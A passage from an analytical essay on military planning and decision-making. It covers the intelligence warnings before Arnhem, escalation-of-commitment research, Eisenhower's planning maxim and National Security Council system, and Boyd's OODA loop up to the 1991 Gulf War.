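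The landings were to take three days. According to the RAF Museum's *The Royal Air Force and Operation Market Garden*, planners considered flying twice on the first day but decided there was too little daylight, ground crews could not repair the aircraft in time, and tired aircrews would make mistakes. The plan therefore needed several days of good flying weather. Fog in England delayed the second day's flight by five hours. Brice (2024) quotes an RAF historian who thought the position on the ground could not be retrieved after this gap. The airborne army later admitted that the weather had been no worse than it could have expected.

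Above all, the plan assumed weak resistance. In late August, Eisenhower's headquarters wrote in an intelligence summary that "the enemy in the West has had it". Four days before the landings, the British Airborne Corps estimated that the Germans had at most 50 to 100 tanks in and around the Netherlands.

### The warnings

Evidence against this assumption reached Montgomery's headquarters the day after he chose Arnhem. The main items, as Ritchie reconstructs them, were these:

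| September | Evidence | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th–6th | Decoded German signals sending two SS armoured divisions, the 9th and 10th, to refit around Arnhem | Montgomery's staff and Dempsey, the Second Army's commander; airborne officers got a disguised version | The staff doubted that the divisions were a serious threat. Dempsey asked to cross the Rhine at Wesel instead. Montgomery kept Arnhem but enlarged the airborne force |
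| From the 5th | Air photographs of the German 15th Army escaping by ferry across the Scheldt estuary | British intelligence officers | They expected to meet some of these troops, but the plan stayed the same |
| 11th–14th | Dutch resistance reports of the 9th SS division in and near Arnhem | Montgomery's staff and Eisenhower's headquarters | Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, proposed landing a second division at Arnhem. Montgomery refused |
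| 12th | Air photographs of tanks in a wood north of Arnhem | Major Brian Urquhart, the Airborne Corps intelligence chief, and his commander, Frederick Browning | Browning questioned whether the tanks even worked. Urquhart soon lost his post, officially on medical grounds |

Ritchie's dates show that the warning about the two divisions reached Montgomery's headquarters at least four days before Eisenhower approved Market. MacDonald, writing in 1960 when the decoded signals were still secret, thought it had come too late to affect Eisenhower's decision. The warning had some effect, since the growing signs of resistance led Montgomery to use three divisions instead of one.

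After that the official estimates became more optimistic, although the reports did not. On 12 September the airborne army's head of intelligence visited Belgium and found the staffs there playing down any German activity around Arnhem. On the 13th, 1st Airborne still warned in a summary of some 10,000 troops to the north, possibly including the remains of one or two armoured divisions. The next day's summary, which drew on what the head of intelligence had learned in Belgium, stated that "a more optimistic estimate can be made". Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade had to capture the Arnhem bridge, had heard about the SS corps in a briefing for Comet. He recalled no mention of it in later briefings, and wrote that he "certainly never considered it" in his plan. In this case the planners seem to have lost knowledge from the earlier planning when they replanned.

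### What the photographs showed

Cornelius Ryan's 1974 book *A Bridge Too Far* and the film based on it made the photographs the most famous of the warnings. Historians searched British archives for them without success until 2014, when a picture of tanks in the wood turned up in a Dutch university's collection.

Ritchie argues that the photograph showed much less than the legend claims. The tanks he could identify were old models with short guns, which front-line units had mostly stopped using. He thinks they probably belonged to a training regiment of the Hermann Göring Division, which had just been ordered south. Another aircraft photographed the parking area late that afternoon, and the tanks were gone. On 17 September the regiment's tanks were near Son, far to the south, where they fled from American paratroopers and Allied fighter-bombers. An experienced officer could reasonably have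 concluded from the photographs that this was a second-rate unit. Urquhart was right to worry, but these tanks had no part in the defeat at Arnhem.

Hardly any German tanks were near Arnhem when the landings began, and most of those that fought there came later from Germany or other fronts. The British had expected some armour and brought anti-tank guns, but they had not expected the Germans to gather so many men so quickly. Local German commanders had arranged in advance to form emergency units from trainees, garrison troops and other men at hand, and some of these units were fighting within 24 hours. The SS corps had also trained intensively against airborne landings before Normandy. The defenders therefore benefited more than the attackers from prepared alternatives and practice, two products of planning that can outlast the plan itself.

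Piper (1997), in *Intelligence Planning for Airborne Operations*, likewise calls the supposed intelligence failure a myth and looks at the leaders' decisions instead. Montgomery later conceded that he had known the SS corps was there and had been wrong to think it could not fight effectively.

### Experiments on escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for putting more into a failing course of action, especially one that a person chose. Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on it in 1976. Each participant played an executive at a company with falling income. Some chose whether the consumer or industrial product line would receive $10 million for development, and the others read that someone else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million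 between the two. When the chosen line had done worse, participants who had picked it themselves gave it far more than those who had not. Both groups saw the same figures, so the difference must have come from having made the choice.

Later tests have had mixed results. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of the task to 365 people, about 50% more than Staw used, and found no escalation. Participants gave more to the line that was doing well, whoever had chosen it. The researchers had left out a step in which Staw's deciders briefly justified their choice, because they thought it mixed the effect of responsibility with that of better memory. But defending a choice may help commit people to it, so the omission could explain some of the difference. The researchers also list earlier replications that found the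 effect in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), Martens and Orzen used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that participants reacted differently to bad news when they had themselves made an investment that lost money. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and others pooled the earlier research, but pooling published studies cannot fully make up for failed ones that nobody published. The effect probably occurs under some conditions and is less dependable than Staw's result suggested.

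The cause may also differ from the one Staw proposed. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who choose a course usually prefer it, while people who inherit one may not. In their two experiments, participants who had not made the choice but liked it persisted about as much as those who had made it. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found in three experiments that people in this position did not search for information in a biased way. Their result fits Arnhem fairly well, since the staffs there collected plenty of unwelcome reports but misjudged what they meant.

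Aviation researchers describe a similar tendency, called plan continuation bias, in crews who continue towards a landing after the weather or the approach has deteriorated. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester reported in 2026 that innovation managers' persistence depended on whether their earlier mistake had been continuing a bad project or dropping a good one. The airborne commanders had seen eighteen plans abandoned, which may have affected how they felt about abandoning another, although most of those cancellations had been sensible.

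### A reasonable gamble or irrational persistence

These experiments match Arnhem only in part. Staw's participants had watched an investment fail, whereas Montgomery had warnings about an operation that had not yet begun. And an operation can be worth launching even if it will probably fail. Suppose success would gain G and failure would cost L, both compared with cancelling, and the chance of success is p. Launching is better on average when

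p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (G + L).

To use invented numbers, if the gain from success were four times the loss from failure, launching would make sense at any chance of success above 20%. Even a true and important warning that lowered the estimated chance from 60% to 40% would then not be a reason to cancel.

MacDonald makes a good case that the operation could have gained a lot. The Germans were disorganized, the Allied pursuit was losing momentum, and a crossing of the Rhine might have opened the way into northern Germany. The war correspondent Chester Wilmot, quoted by American Heritage, called the operation "the last, slender chance" of ending the war in 1944. The senior officers who objected tried to improve the plan rather than stop it. Dempsey wanted a different crossing, and Bedell Smith wanted a stronger force at Arnhem.

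The harm to the Allies went beyond the loss of one division. Three newly arrived American divisions gave up their trucks to bring the British an extra 500 tons of supplies a day, and stayed in Normandy. The operation also delayed the opening of Antwerp, a port the Allies had captured almost intact but could not use while the Germans held the banks of the Scheldt. Eisenhower knowingly accepted that delay, expecting that even a partial success would help the later fight for the estuary.

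On this evidence, approving Market on 10 September was a defensible gamble, but the handling of reports over the following week looks more like irrational persistence. Montgomery's staff kept insisting that the two SS divisions hardly mattered, when they could have argued that the operation was worth launching despite them. Commanders who knowingly accept a higher risk also have good reason to warn the brigade that will face it, but Lathbury's later briefings left out the SS corps.

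### Making it easier to stop

The Allies had cancelled many airborne operations that summer, usually because their own troops were about to reach the objective, so nobody had to admit that the plan was bad. Neither Ritchie nor MacDonald describes a similar condition for reconsidering an operation because of German strength. The commanders could have set one on 10 September, for instance by agreeing to ask Eisenhower for a fresh decision if a second source confirmed the decoded signals. The Dutch reports would have met that condition about three days before the landings.

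Such a condition could also trigger an automatic cancellation. Airlines similarly require crews to break off a landing if the aircraft is not stable by a set height. That works when people can say in advance which facts should decide the matter. For situations that change unpredictably, *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) suggests planning to think the decision through again at the critical point. The idea was a hypothesis, but it suits Arnhem, where the reports were ambiguous and the possible gain was high.

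Someone also needs the authority to act on the condition. Bedell Smith could only recommend a change to Montgomery, who by Smith's account "ridiculed the idea". In June, by contrast, Eisenhower had decided about the weather himself, with a deadline and a prearranged signal for turning the ships back. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross recommended that someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it. In 1989 Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found conditional support for this in a working organization. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the result of a 2022 test of the same remedy as mixed. If Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues are right, a new person who already likes the plan will hold to it just as firmly, so the decision should go to someone with no strong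 preference for it.

A strict condition for cancelling would sometimes stop a good operation. Leigh-Mallory's forecast of more than 50% casualties in the Normandy parachute drops might have met such a condition, but the forecast was far too high. At Arnhem, the decision to cancel also had to come before the aircraft left on 17 September, because stopping after the first troops had landed would have meant abandoning them.

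## Eisenhower's version of the maxim, 1950 to 1957

Eisenhower had commanded in Normandy and approved Market Garden, but he made the second half of the maxim famous later, as president. He was then preparing the government for a nuclear attack, an emergency it had never faced.

### From a 1950 letter to Nixon's memoir

Eisenhower's earliest known version is in a 1950 letter to a US diplomat, written while he was president of Columbia University. He credited an unnamed "very successful soldier" with the words "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." Quote Investigator, a website that traces sayings, found the line, and a city planner's blog reprints its findings in *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020). The site also lists two forerunners. In 1877 a war correspondent for the London Daily News wrote that plans are worthless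 once the fighting has begun and that everything then depends on the inspiration of the moment, which gives planning no credit. Winston Churchill came closer in a memoir of his youth, where he wrote that the best generals get the results of planning without tying themselves to a plan.

In 1957 Eisenhower dropped the word "peace-time" and said, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The version people now quote most often comes from his vice-president, Richard Nixon. According to WIST, Nixon's *Six Crises* (1962) quotes Eisenhower as saying that in preparing for battle he had always found that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". 19FortyFive's *Army Quote of the Day By General Dwight D. Eisenhower* prints this version without mentioning Nixon. Nixon may well have heard Eisenhower say it, but this version presents a saying Eisenhower had borrowed as a lesson from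 his own battles.

Eisenhower's claim in the letter was narrower. It covered plans that an army writes in peacetime, before it knows whom it will fight or where, but not, for example, the loading schedule for a landing three weeks away. It still went further than Moltke, who thought peacetime was exactly when a staff could settle the deployment reliably.

### The speech of 14 November 1957

*Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reprints the passage of the speech that contains the saying. The passage begins with a story about the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. Before the United States entered the First World War, the college used maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne for its problems. Some "young Turks" thought it silly to use maps of a region where the American army was unlikely to fight, so the college switched to maps of places such as Gettysburg, Pennsylvania,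 and the country around Leavenworth. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

Eisenhower may have embellished the story a little. American troops did most of their fighting in 1918, so a change two years earlier, as he described, would have come in about 1916, when French and German armies had already been fighting in those regions for two years.

The story also fits the slogan badly. The reformers' mistake was to choose the wrong ground, and that matters only if rehearsing on the right ground is worth more. So the story mostly supports the second item on the list of what planning can leave behind, knowledge of ground and limits. To show that planning helps even when the plan is wrong, Eisenhower would have had to add that officers trained on the Gettysburg maps did well in France anyway. He could have made that case, since Leavenworth graduates held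 many of the important staff posts there, but he left it out. Eliason (2016), in *Executive Summary*, an editor's introduction to a US military journal, supplies the missing step. He grants that the European maps were the right choice and takes Eisenhower to mean that the skills mattered more than the plans. (He also has the officers' superiors impose the American maps, whereas Eisenhower blamed the young reformers.)

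Eisenhower then argued that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone has planned. The first thing to do, he said, is to take all the plans off the top shelf, throw them out of the window and start again. But people who have not been planning cannot even begin the work, or at least not intelligently. He told his listeners to keep themselves "steeped in the character of the problem" they might one day have to solve.

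The definition supports a weaker claim than Eisenhower wanted. An event can be unexpected in its timing but familiar in most other respects, and a plan for the familiar part is worth keeping. Nobody knows when a fire will start, for example, but an evacuation plan can still show people where the stairs are. The blogger who reprinted the Quote Investigator entry had worked in both military and city planning, and he objected to the slogan on similar grounds. He called it catchy but inaccurate, because a clear written plan also records what the participants have agreed to do.

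Eisenhower's claim for planning was fairly modest. He thought people who have studied a problem can begin work on it sooner and more sensibly than people who have not. That is easier to defend than the slogan "planning is everything", though less memorable. A Wall Street Journal editorial remarked that some listeners reacted to the slogan as if the president were talking in riddles.

The following spring, Eisenhower used the same idea to argue for looser laws. In *Remarks at Annual Convention of the United States Chamber of Commerce* (1958), he asked Congress not to write every detail of military organization into statute, because war "always occurs in a way other than that we expected". He gave the example of Pearl Harbor, which he said no soldier or politician he knew of had guessed at. But American carriers had made a mock attack on Pearl Harbor in a 1932 exercise, and in March 1941 two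 air commanders in Hawaii warned in a report that Japan might start a war with a surprise air raid there. Planners had foreseen the attack fairly accurately, but the defenders were still unready, so planning can produce knowledge that nobody uses.

### The National Defense Executive Reserve

In 1957 Eisenhower spoke to about 1,200 members of the National Defense Executive Reserve, according to Time. He had founded the Reserve through *Executive Order 10660* (1956) to train people from business and government for executive posts in federal agencies during an emergency. The Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned how the economy would support a war, ran the programme. A railway manager might learn to help run transport, or a banker to help run credit, after an attack that had killed many of the officials who normally did so.

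The order allowed reservists only to receive training and barred them from acting or advising on any business pending before an agency. The rule was sensible, since many of them worked for companies that dealt with the government, but it left them practising for jobs they had never done, alongside officials they hardly knew. Still, the Reserve was itself a product of planning. It put in place a list of trained people with assignments, which Eisenhower would hardly have wanted to discard along with the plans.

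Eisenhower spoke soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October and a second on 3 November. Time wrote that the second launch brought the administration "under new and stinging fire", and the Senate's Democratic leader, Lyndon Johnson, was preparing an investigation of the defence programme. In a broadcast from Oklahoma the night before the speech, Eisenhower listed four tasks for the armed forces, the last of which was to keep reserve strength for "unforeseen emergency demands".

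The satellites mattered to emergency planners because a rocket that could put one into orbit could also carry a bomb to an American city. A bomber took hours to arrive, but a missile would take about half an hour. Much of the government's civil defence planning in the mid-1950s relied on evacuating cities, which needed the longer warning, so by November 1957 that planning was going out of date. Two months earlier, in *Remarks Marking the Opening of National Civil Defense Week*, Eisenhower (1957) had called civil defence as important to the nation's welfare as military defence.

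### Three teams argue over Soviet policy

In his *Address at the Graduation Ceremonies, United States Military Academy* (1955), Eisenhower said that his own West Point class of 1915 had complacently thought its future "predictable in pattern and design". He still objected to improvising in government. In a 1956 speech quoted by the Eisenhower Library, he recalled a predecessor who compared himself to a football quarterback, unable to call the next play until he saw how the last one turned out. Eisenhower said that might be a good way to run a football team, but "it is no way to run a government".

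Eisenhower's best-known planning exercise began in May 1953, a few months after he took office, with a conversation in the Solarium, a sunroom on the top floor of the White House. He and his advisers disagreed about how to deal with the Soviet Union, so he had three teams each prepare the strongest case for a different policy. The teams worked in secret at the National War College for about five weeks.

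- Team A, under the diplomat George Kennan, argued for containment: the United States should strengthen its allies, hold the existing boundary and wait for the Soviet system to weaken.
- Team B, under Major General James McCormack, wanted to announce a line around the Soviet bloc and treat any advance across it as the start of a general war.
- Team C, under Vice Admiral Richard Conolly, wanted to win territory back from communist control by political, economic and covert pressure, and accepted a greater risk of war.

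They presented their cases to the National Security Council, the president's main committee on foreign and military policy, on 16 July. Eisenhower summed up without notes and asked the teams to combine their best features. The members doubted this was possible because the teams disagreed about how much risk to run. The council's staff had to write the combined policy. The policy Eisenhower approved in October 1953 was closest to Kennan's case, but it relied more on nuclear weapons than Kennan wanted and kept some of Team C's covert pressure.

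The 1953 exercise avoided the German General Staff's mistake of keeping only one worked-out plan before 1914. Each option had a team whose job was to make it look workable, and the teams had to give figures and answer questions. But Eisenhower chose the options himself, and no team argued for a serious attempt to negotiate an end to the Cold War.

The policy was tested in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary. The 1953 document had already concluded that no major satellite state was likely to leave the Soviet bloc except through war or Soviet consent. Eisenhower did not intervene, and he did not have to work out the risks from the beginning. He would probably have stayed out even without the exercise, since the danger of nuclear war was plain. Senior officials had learned from the planning, but it had done less for the people who carried out the policy. The policy failed to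 restrain the American-funded Radio Free Europe, some of whose broadcasts encouraged Hungarians to expect help.

### The Planning Board and the evacuation drills

Solarium happened only once, and the National Security Council's Planning Board did the routine work. Eisenhower set up the board in March 1953 on the advice of Robert Cutler, a Boston banker who became his assistant for national security. Its members were senior officials from the departments represented on the council, with advisers from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA. They met several times a week to draft policy papers. When they could not agree, they were supposed to print the competing versions side by side so the council could argue over them in front of the president. Another body, the Operations Coordinating Board, followed up on what the departments did afterwards.

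From 1954 the government also rehearsed its response to a nuclear attack in a yearly civil defence exercise called Operation Alert. In June 1955 Eisenhower and thousands of federal employees left Washington for emergency sites in the surrounding states. During the exercise he proclaimed a simulated state of martial law, which surprised the civil defence officials, whose plans left civilians in charge. The drill exposed a basic disagreement about who would govern after an attack, before the disagreement could do harm. It was less realistic in other ways, because everyone knew the date beforehand and officials who left home for three days did not have to abandon their families to an attack.

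The nuclear attack never came, so we can't tell from the drills and the Executive Reserve whether this kind of planning would have worked. The Reserve came about as close as it ever did to being needed on 22 October 1962, when President Kennedy told the country about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Its third training conference met that day, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Mr. Fowler, before the Third Training Conference* (1962).

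### Paper or judgment

Critics thought the council's system mainly produced documents. The most influential critics were on a Senate subcommittee, led by the Democrat Henry Jackson, that studied the system from 1959 to 1961. They argued that officials from rival departments bargained over a paper's wording until none objected. They said the president therefore received a compromise instead of the choice he needed, worded so generally that each department could carry on as before.

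There is some evidence for this in the council's own records. One from 1957, in an online archive of nuclear documents run by the advocacy organization ICAAD, shows the council taking up the definition of "mobilization base", roughly the industrial and military capacity that a country keeps ready for war. The record cites one memorandum from 1 March and two more from late July. The Planning Board had made a recommendation and the Joint Chiefs had agreed to it, but Cutler still had to brief the council before anyone could discuss it. The definition probably affected how much capacity the government would pay to keep in reserve, so the time was not simply wasted, though a senator might understandably have found the process absurd.

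The meetings could also be too large for a real argument. On 7 November 1957 Eisenhower called in 45 advisers for what The Harvard Crimson's *Ike describes science program parley bid* (1957) reported as his largest council meeting so far, and 62 people attended one the following week. Years of joint planning also did not stop the armed services from quarrelling. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records a White House discussion, ten days before the speech, of how rivalry over missiles was spreading to industry and the universities. Eisenhower said the key question was why the country could not "be one in national defense". Joint planning evidently does little to create shared purpose when the planners' departments compete for the same money.

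The criticism fitted a wider view of Eisenhower as a president who let his staff do the thinking. His reputation was low after he left office, according to the Roosevelt Institute for American Studies' *Dwight D. Eisenhowers Office Files Part 1* (2021). It recovered when his private papers became available. The guide to *The Diaries of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (2021) predicts that his clear, concise letters will help erase the picture of a "fuzzy, fumbling incompetent". The political scientist Fred Greenstein used such papers in *The Hidden-Hand Presidency* (1982) to argue that Eisenhower directed policy much more closely than he let the public see. On this view, the board's papers mattered mainly as preparation for the council's debates, and Eisenhower often made his decisions afterwards with a few advisers in his office. Eisenhower defended the system in a 1967 essay, writing that an official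 decides well in an emergency if he has been living with the problem before it becomes acute.

Defenders of Eisenhower's planning system like to cite the Bay of Pigs above all, but it supports their case less than it seems to, because his system would not have examined the plan either. The CIA had started preparing the operation under Eisenhower, who handled covert action through a small secret group and kept it away from the Planning Board. Kennedy abolished the Planning Board and the Operations Coordinating Board soon after he took office in 1961, and in April he approved a landing by Cuban exiles that failed within three days. By Eisenhower's account, he asked Kennedy at Camp David that month whether he had made his advisers debate the plan in front of him before he approved it, and Kennedy admitted that he had not really done so.

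*How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), by Greenstein and John Burke, offers a better comparison. It examines Eisenhower's decision in 1954 not to rescue the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu and Lyndon Johnson's decision in 1965 to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. Greenstein and Burke found that Eisenhower's advisers argued more openly and systematically in front of him, while Johnson's often failed to confront one another's assumptions. The advisory systems cannot fully explain the different decisions, because the two presidents also differed in military experience and Johnson inherited a much larger American commitment. But the 1954 debates are evidence that Eisenhower's meetings made advisers test one another's views before he decided, and did not just produce paperwork.

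## Boyd's OODA loop and the case for speed of adaptation

Eisenhower wanted officials to study a problem before it became urgent. John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who took up military theory in retirement, was more interested in what people do once the fighting has started. He argued that a side gains a great advantage by adapting to change faster than its opponent. He described adaptation as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which he called the OODA loop.

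### From air combat to a general theory

Boyd flew in Korea at the very end of the war, then spent six years teaching and studying tactics at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb faster and fly higher than the American F-86 Sabre, yet the Americans shot down more aircraft than they lost. According to Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote the introductory essay in Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), Boyd attributed this to good training, a cockpit with a clear view, and the Sabre's ability to switch quickly from one manoeuvre to another. Boyd called such a switch a "fast transient", which leaves the other pilot responding to a manoeuvre that is already over.

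In a note reproduced in Brown's *Opportunity Lost* (2021), Boyd wrote that the idea for the loop came from flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototype fighters that competed in the early 1970s. He denied that it came directly from Korea, although many accounts trace it there. He did use Korea as an example. The slides in his *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, which Air University Press published in 2018, list the F-86 against the MiG-15 alongside the German defeat of France in 1940 and an Israeli raid in 1976.

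Boyd wrote "Destruction and Creation" in 1976, a year after he retired. The essay is about the mental models people use to understand the world, and it doesn't mention the loop. Boyd argued that no model fits a changing world for long, so people have to take their old ideas apart and combine the pieces in new ways. His favourite example in later briefings was the snowmobile, which he put together in his imagination from skis, an outboard motor, bicycle handlebars and the treads of a toy tractor.

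He then spent about ten years on "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing on military history that grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours. On one slide, he advises commanders to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, to get inside the adversary's loop. Boyd meant that they should change the situation faster than the opponent can make sense of it. By the time the opponent has understood one move and ordered a response, the next move has made that response useless, and eventually the opponent panics or freezes.

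### What the loop contains

Boyd was still describing the loop as a plain sequence in 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about his ideas. He didn't draw it until 1995. Chet Richards, the friend who turned his pencil draft into a computer graphic, recalls in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), on the same blog, that they argued mostly about the arrows inside the orientation stage. The finished sketch has the usual four stages but doesn't arrange them in a circle. An invented example, in which a company commander hears engines behind the enemy line at night, can show how it works.

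- **Observation** takes in outside information, changing circumstances and the results of earlier actions. Here it is the noise of the engines.
- **Orientation** is making sense of what one observes. The commander has to judge whether the enemy is leaving or bringing up reinforcements. Boyd listed five influences on this judgment: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and the analysis and synthesis he had described in 1976.
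- **Decision** is choosing what to do. Boyd labelled it a hypothesis, because it rests on a guess. The commander guesses that the enemy is leaving and decides to send a patrol.
- **Action** is carrying out the decision, and Boyd labelled it a test. If the patrol meets heavy fire, the guess was probably wrong.

Information flows forward through the four stages, and feedback from decisions and actions returns to observation, which never stops. Boyd also drew two arrows from orientation, which he labeled "implicit guidance and control". One skips the decision and goes to action, as when a trained gun crew returns fire without waiting for an order. The other goes back to observation, because what people already believe affects where they look. For example, a commander who was once fooled by engine noise will send someone to check for tracks.

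Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes the other three. A commander who misunderstands the situation looks in the wrong places, chooses badly and may misread the results. The simple circle gives all four stages equal weight, so a staff might think it can improve just by hurrying through them. In the full sketch, much of the speed comes from people who understand the situation, and one another, well enough to act without a formal decision. Boyd also warned in his slides that rapid and varied action leads to chaos if the people taking it do not share an aim.

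### How much speed is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why speed can matter. Suppose the situation changes every 12 hours, and each change makes the existing orders useless. A side that needs 4 hours to decide has useful orders for the other 8, while a side that needs 10 hours has them for only 2. The slower side takes two and a half times as long to decide, but its orders are useful for only a quarter as long. In general, if the situation changes every T hours and a side takes d hours to decide, its orders are useful for T − d hours between changes, or never if d is at least T.

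| Time between changes | Fitting orders, 4-hour side | Fitting orders, 10-hour side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6 hours (60%) | none |
| 12 hours | 8 hours (67%) | 2 hours (17%) |
| 240 hours | 236 hours (98%) | 230 hours (96%) |

The top row shows what Boyd meant by getting inside an opponent's loop. If the faster side's moves cut the interval from 12 hours to 10, the slower side never catches up. In the bottom row, where the situation changes every ten days, the difference in speed hardly matters. This fits with *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, in which Greenwood and Hoffman, two retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, argue that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on identifying the right problem.

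The table assumes that both sides understand the situation correctly. Suppose instead that the 4-hour side is right with probability q, that each hour of good orders gains it one point, and that each hour of bad orders costs it one. Over 12 hours it can expect

8 × q − 8 × (1 − q) = 8 × (2q − 1) points.

A side that takes 10 hours to decide and is always right gains 2 points. The faster side does better only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time. If it is right less than half the time, its speed does harm, because it spends more hours carrying out bad orders. Faster decisions would not have helped the staffs before Arnhem, who had the reports in time but misjudged them.

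### The critics and Osinga's defence

Jim Storr, a British officer quoted in *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020), argued that "There is no OODA loop." He calculated that a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently 24 to carry it out, so one loop should take at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster. He concluded that armies observe, orient and act all the time and make decisions only occasionally.

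Storr's calculation is a good argument against the simple circle. But the process he describes is close to Boyd's 1995 sketch, in which observation is continuous and many actions need no separate decision. His objection to Boyd's evidence is harder to answer. He thought it unsafe to use the design of aircraft to draw conclusions about commanding large formations. A pilot sees, decides and acts alone, while a division has thousands of people and several headquarters making decisions at once.

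James Hasík likewise called Boyd's method argument by analogy and his use of science pseudoscience. Boyd had cited Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal mathematical systems, Heisenberg's limit on measuring particles, and the law that disorder in a closed system tends to increase, and concluded from them that an organization that looks only inward will become confused. The conclusion is sensible, but none of the three is about organizations, so the evidence for it has to come from organizations that lost touch with their surroundings.

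Osinga replies that most critics attack the popular version of the loop, drawn as a simple circle, whereas Boyd's real subject was how people and organizations adapt. Boyd also studied how each style of warfare provokes a countermove, and he did not treat fast manoeuvre as the only way to win. Osinga concedes that Boyd picked historical examples to fit patterns he had already seen in air combat. Osinga is right that the full theory is better than the circle, though Boyd himself taught the simple version for more than a decade.

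The richer version is also harder to test. Richards writes that anyone who produces confusion, panic and collapse in an opponent is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws it. If that is the definition, no battle can count against the theory, because any side that routs its opponent was inside the opponent's loop by definition. Richards also cites research by Stephen Biddle, who found that since 1900 the larger force has won only about 60% of the time and the technologically superior one about half. Something other than size or technology may therefore help explain victory, but Biddle's finding is not evidence that speed does.

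Stephen Robinson attacked Boyd's historical sources in *The Blind Strategist* (2021). Boyd had relied on German generals of the Second World War, whose memoirs made their methods look better than they were. Robinson argued that Boyd had also relied on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart. In 1979 and 1980, Boyd and his associates questioned two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, at conferences in the United States. The generals contradicted many of the Americans' assumptions about German tactics. Robinson accused Boyd of ignoring this testimony and misleading his later audiences.

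Brown, a Marine officer who has written a book on Boyd, accepts that the interviews raise valid questions about the theory but rejects the charge of deceit. He objects that Robinson judged Boyd's "fantasy world" by a 1978 version of the briefing, which predates the interviews, although many later versions survive. Brown also found a recording from about 1986 in which Boyd calls Liddell Hart's best-known book "a lot of garbage".

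Brown's evidence shows that Boyd did not follow Liddell Hart uncritically, but it does not show that he corrected what he had taken from the Germans. Boyd's 1987 slides cite a report on Balck and Mellenthin's views and quote Balck in support of trusting subordinates. Boyd had evidently paid attention to the interviews, but he may have kept mainly the parts that suited him. His German examples are therefore weak evidence, though the idea that a confused opponent fights badly does not depend on them.

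### Whether adaptation makes planning unnecessary

If the side that adapts faster wins, a staff might be better off spending its time practising quick responses than writing a plan. Boyd's emphasis on acting without explicit orders seems to support this, as do the drills that American divisions improvised in the Normandy hedgerows.

The best reply, drawn from Boyd's own account of orientation, is that quick decisions are good only if the people making them already understand the situation, and that planning is one way to acquire that understanding. A staff that has worked out how long a column will take to travel a road, or argued over what the enemy might do, has less to find out when the situation changes. Boyd recommended putting people with different skills through a variety of situations together, so that they come to see events in similar ways. The elder Moltke's staff rides did much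 the same. Boyd also quoted the eighteenth-century French officer Pierre de Bourcet, who wrote that "A plan ought to have several branches" so that a commander can switch to another before the enemy has time to think.

Good orientation can come from combat and realistic training as well as from planning. Planning can also make orientation worse, as it did for the German staff after they dropped their eastern plan in 1913. So the reply works well for planning that covers several possible situations, but much less well for one detailed plan.

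### The Gulf War of 1991

Boyd's admirers often credit him with the victory in the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. A US-led coalition began its campaign, code-named Desert Storm, by bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991. Its ground attack began on 24 February and lasted 100 hours. The publisher's page for Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* quotes Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, as saying that Boyd "made Desert Storm possible". Grant Hammond, who edited the book, writes that Boyd visited Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, fairly often before the war. The visits alone do not show what Boyd contributed to the plan.

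He may also have influenced it through AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine at the time, which called for striking deep behind the enemy's front as well as at it. Hammond reports that Boyd often talked with two of the generals who developed it. But *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, by a former officer who learned the doctrine at Army schools in 1984 and 1988, reports that he heard nothing there about Boyd or his loop. Both accounts can be true, since Boyd could have influenced the generals without being mentioned in the lessons. His influence on the Marine Corps is much clearer, because he lectured to its new officers for five years.

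The ground campaign does fit Boyd's ideas in one important way, because the coalition deliberately misled Iraqi commanders about where it would attack. Marines on ships threatened a landing in Kuwait, which kept Iraqi divisions watching the coast while two American corps moved far to the west and prepared to attack around the Iraqi flank. But the operation took months of planning. In October 1990 American planners showed the White House a plan to attack with a single corps, which officials there found too weak and too direct. The wider flank attack needed a second corps from Germany, along with ships, fuel and supplies stockpiled in the desert.

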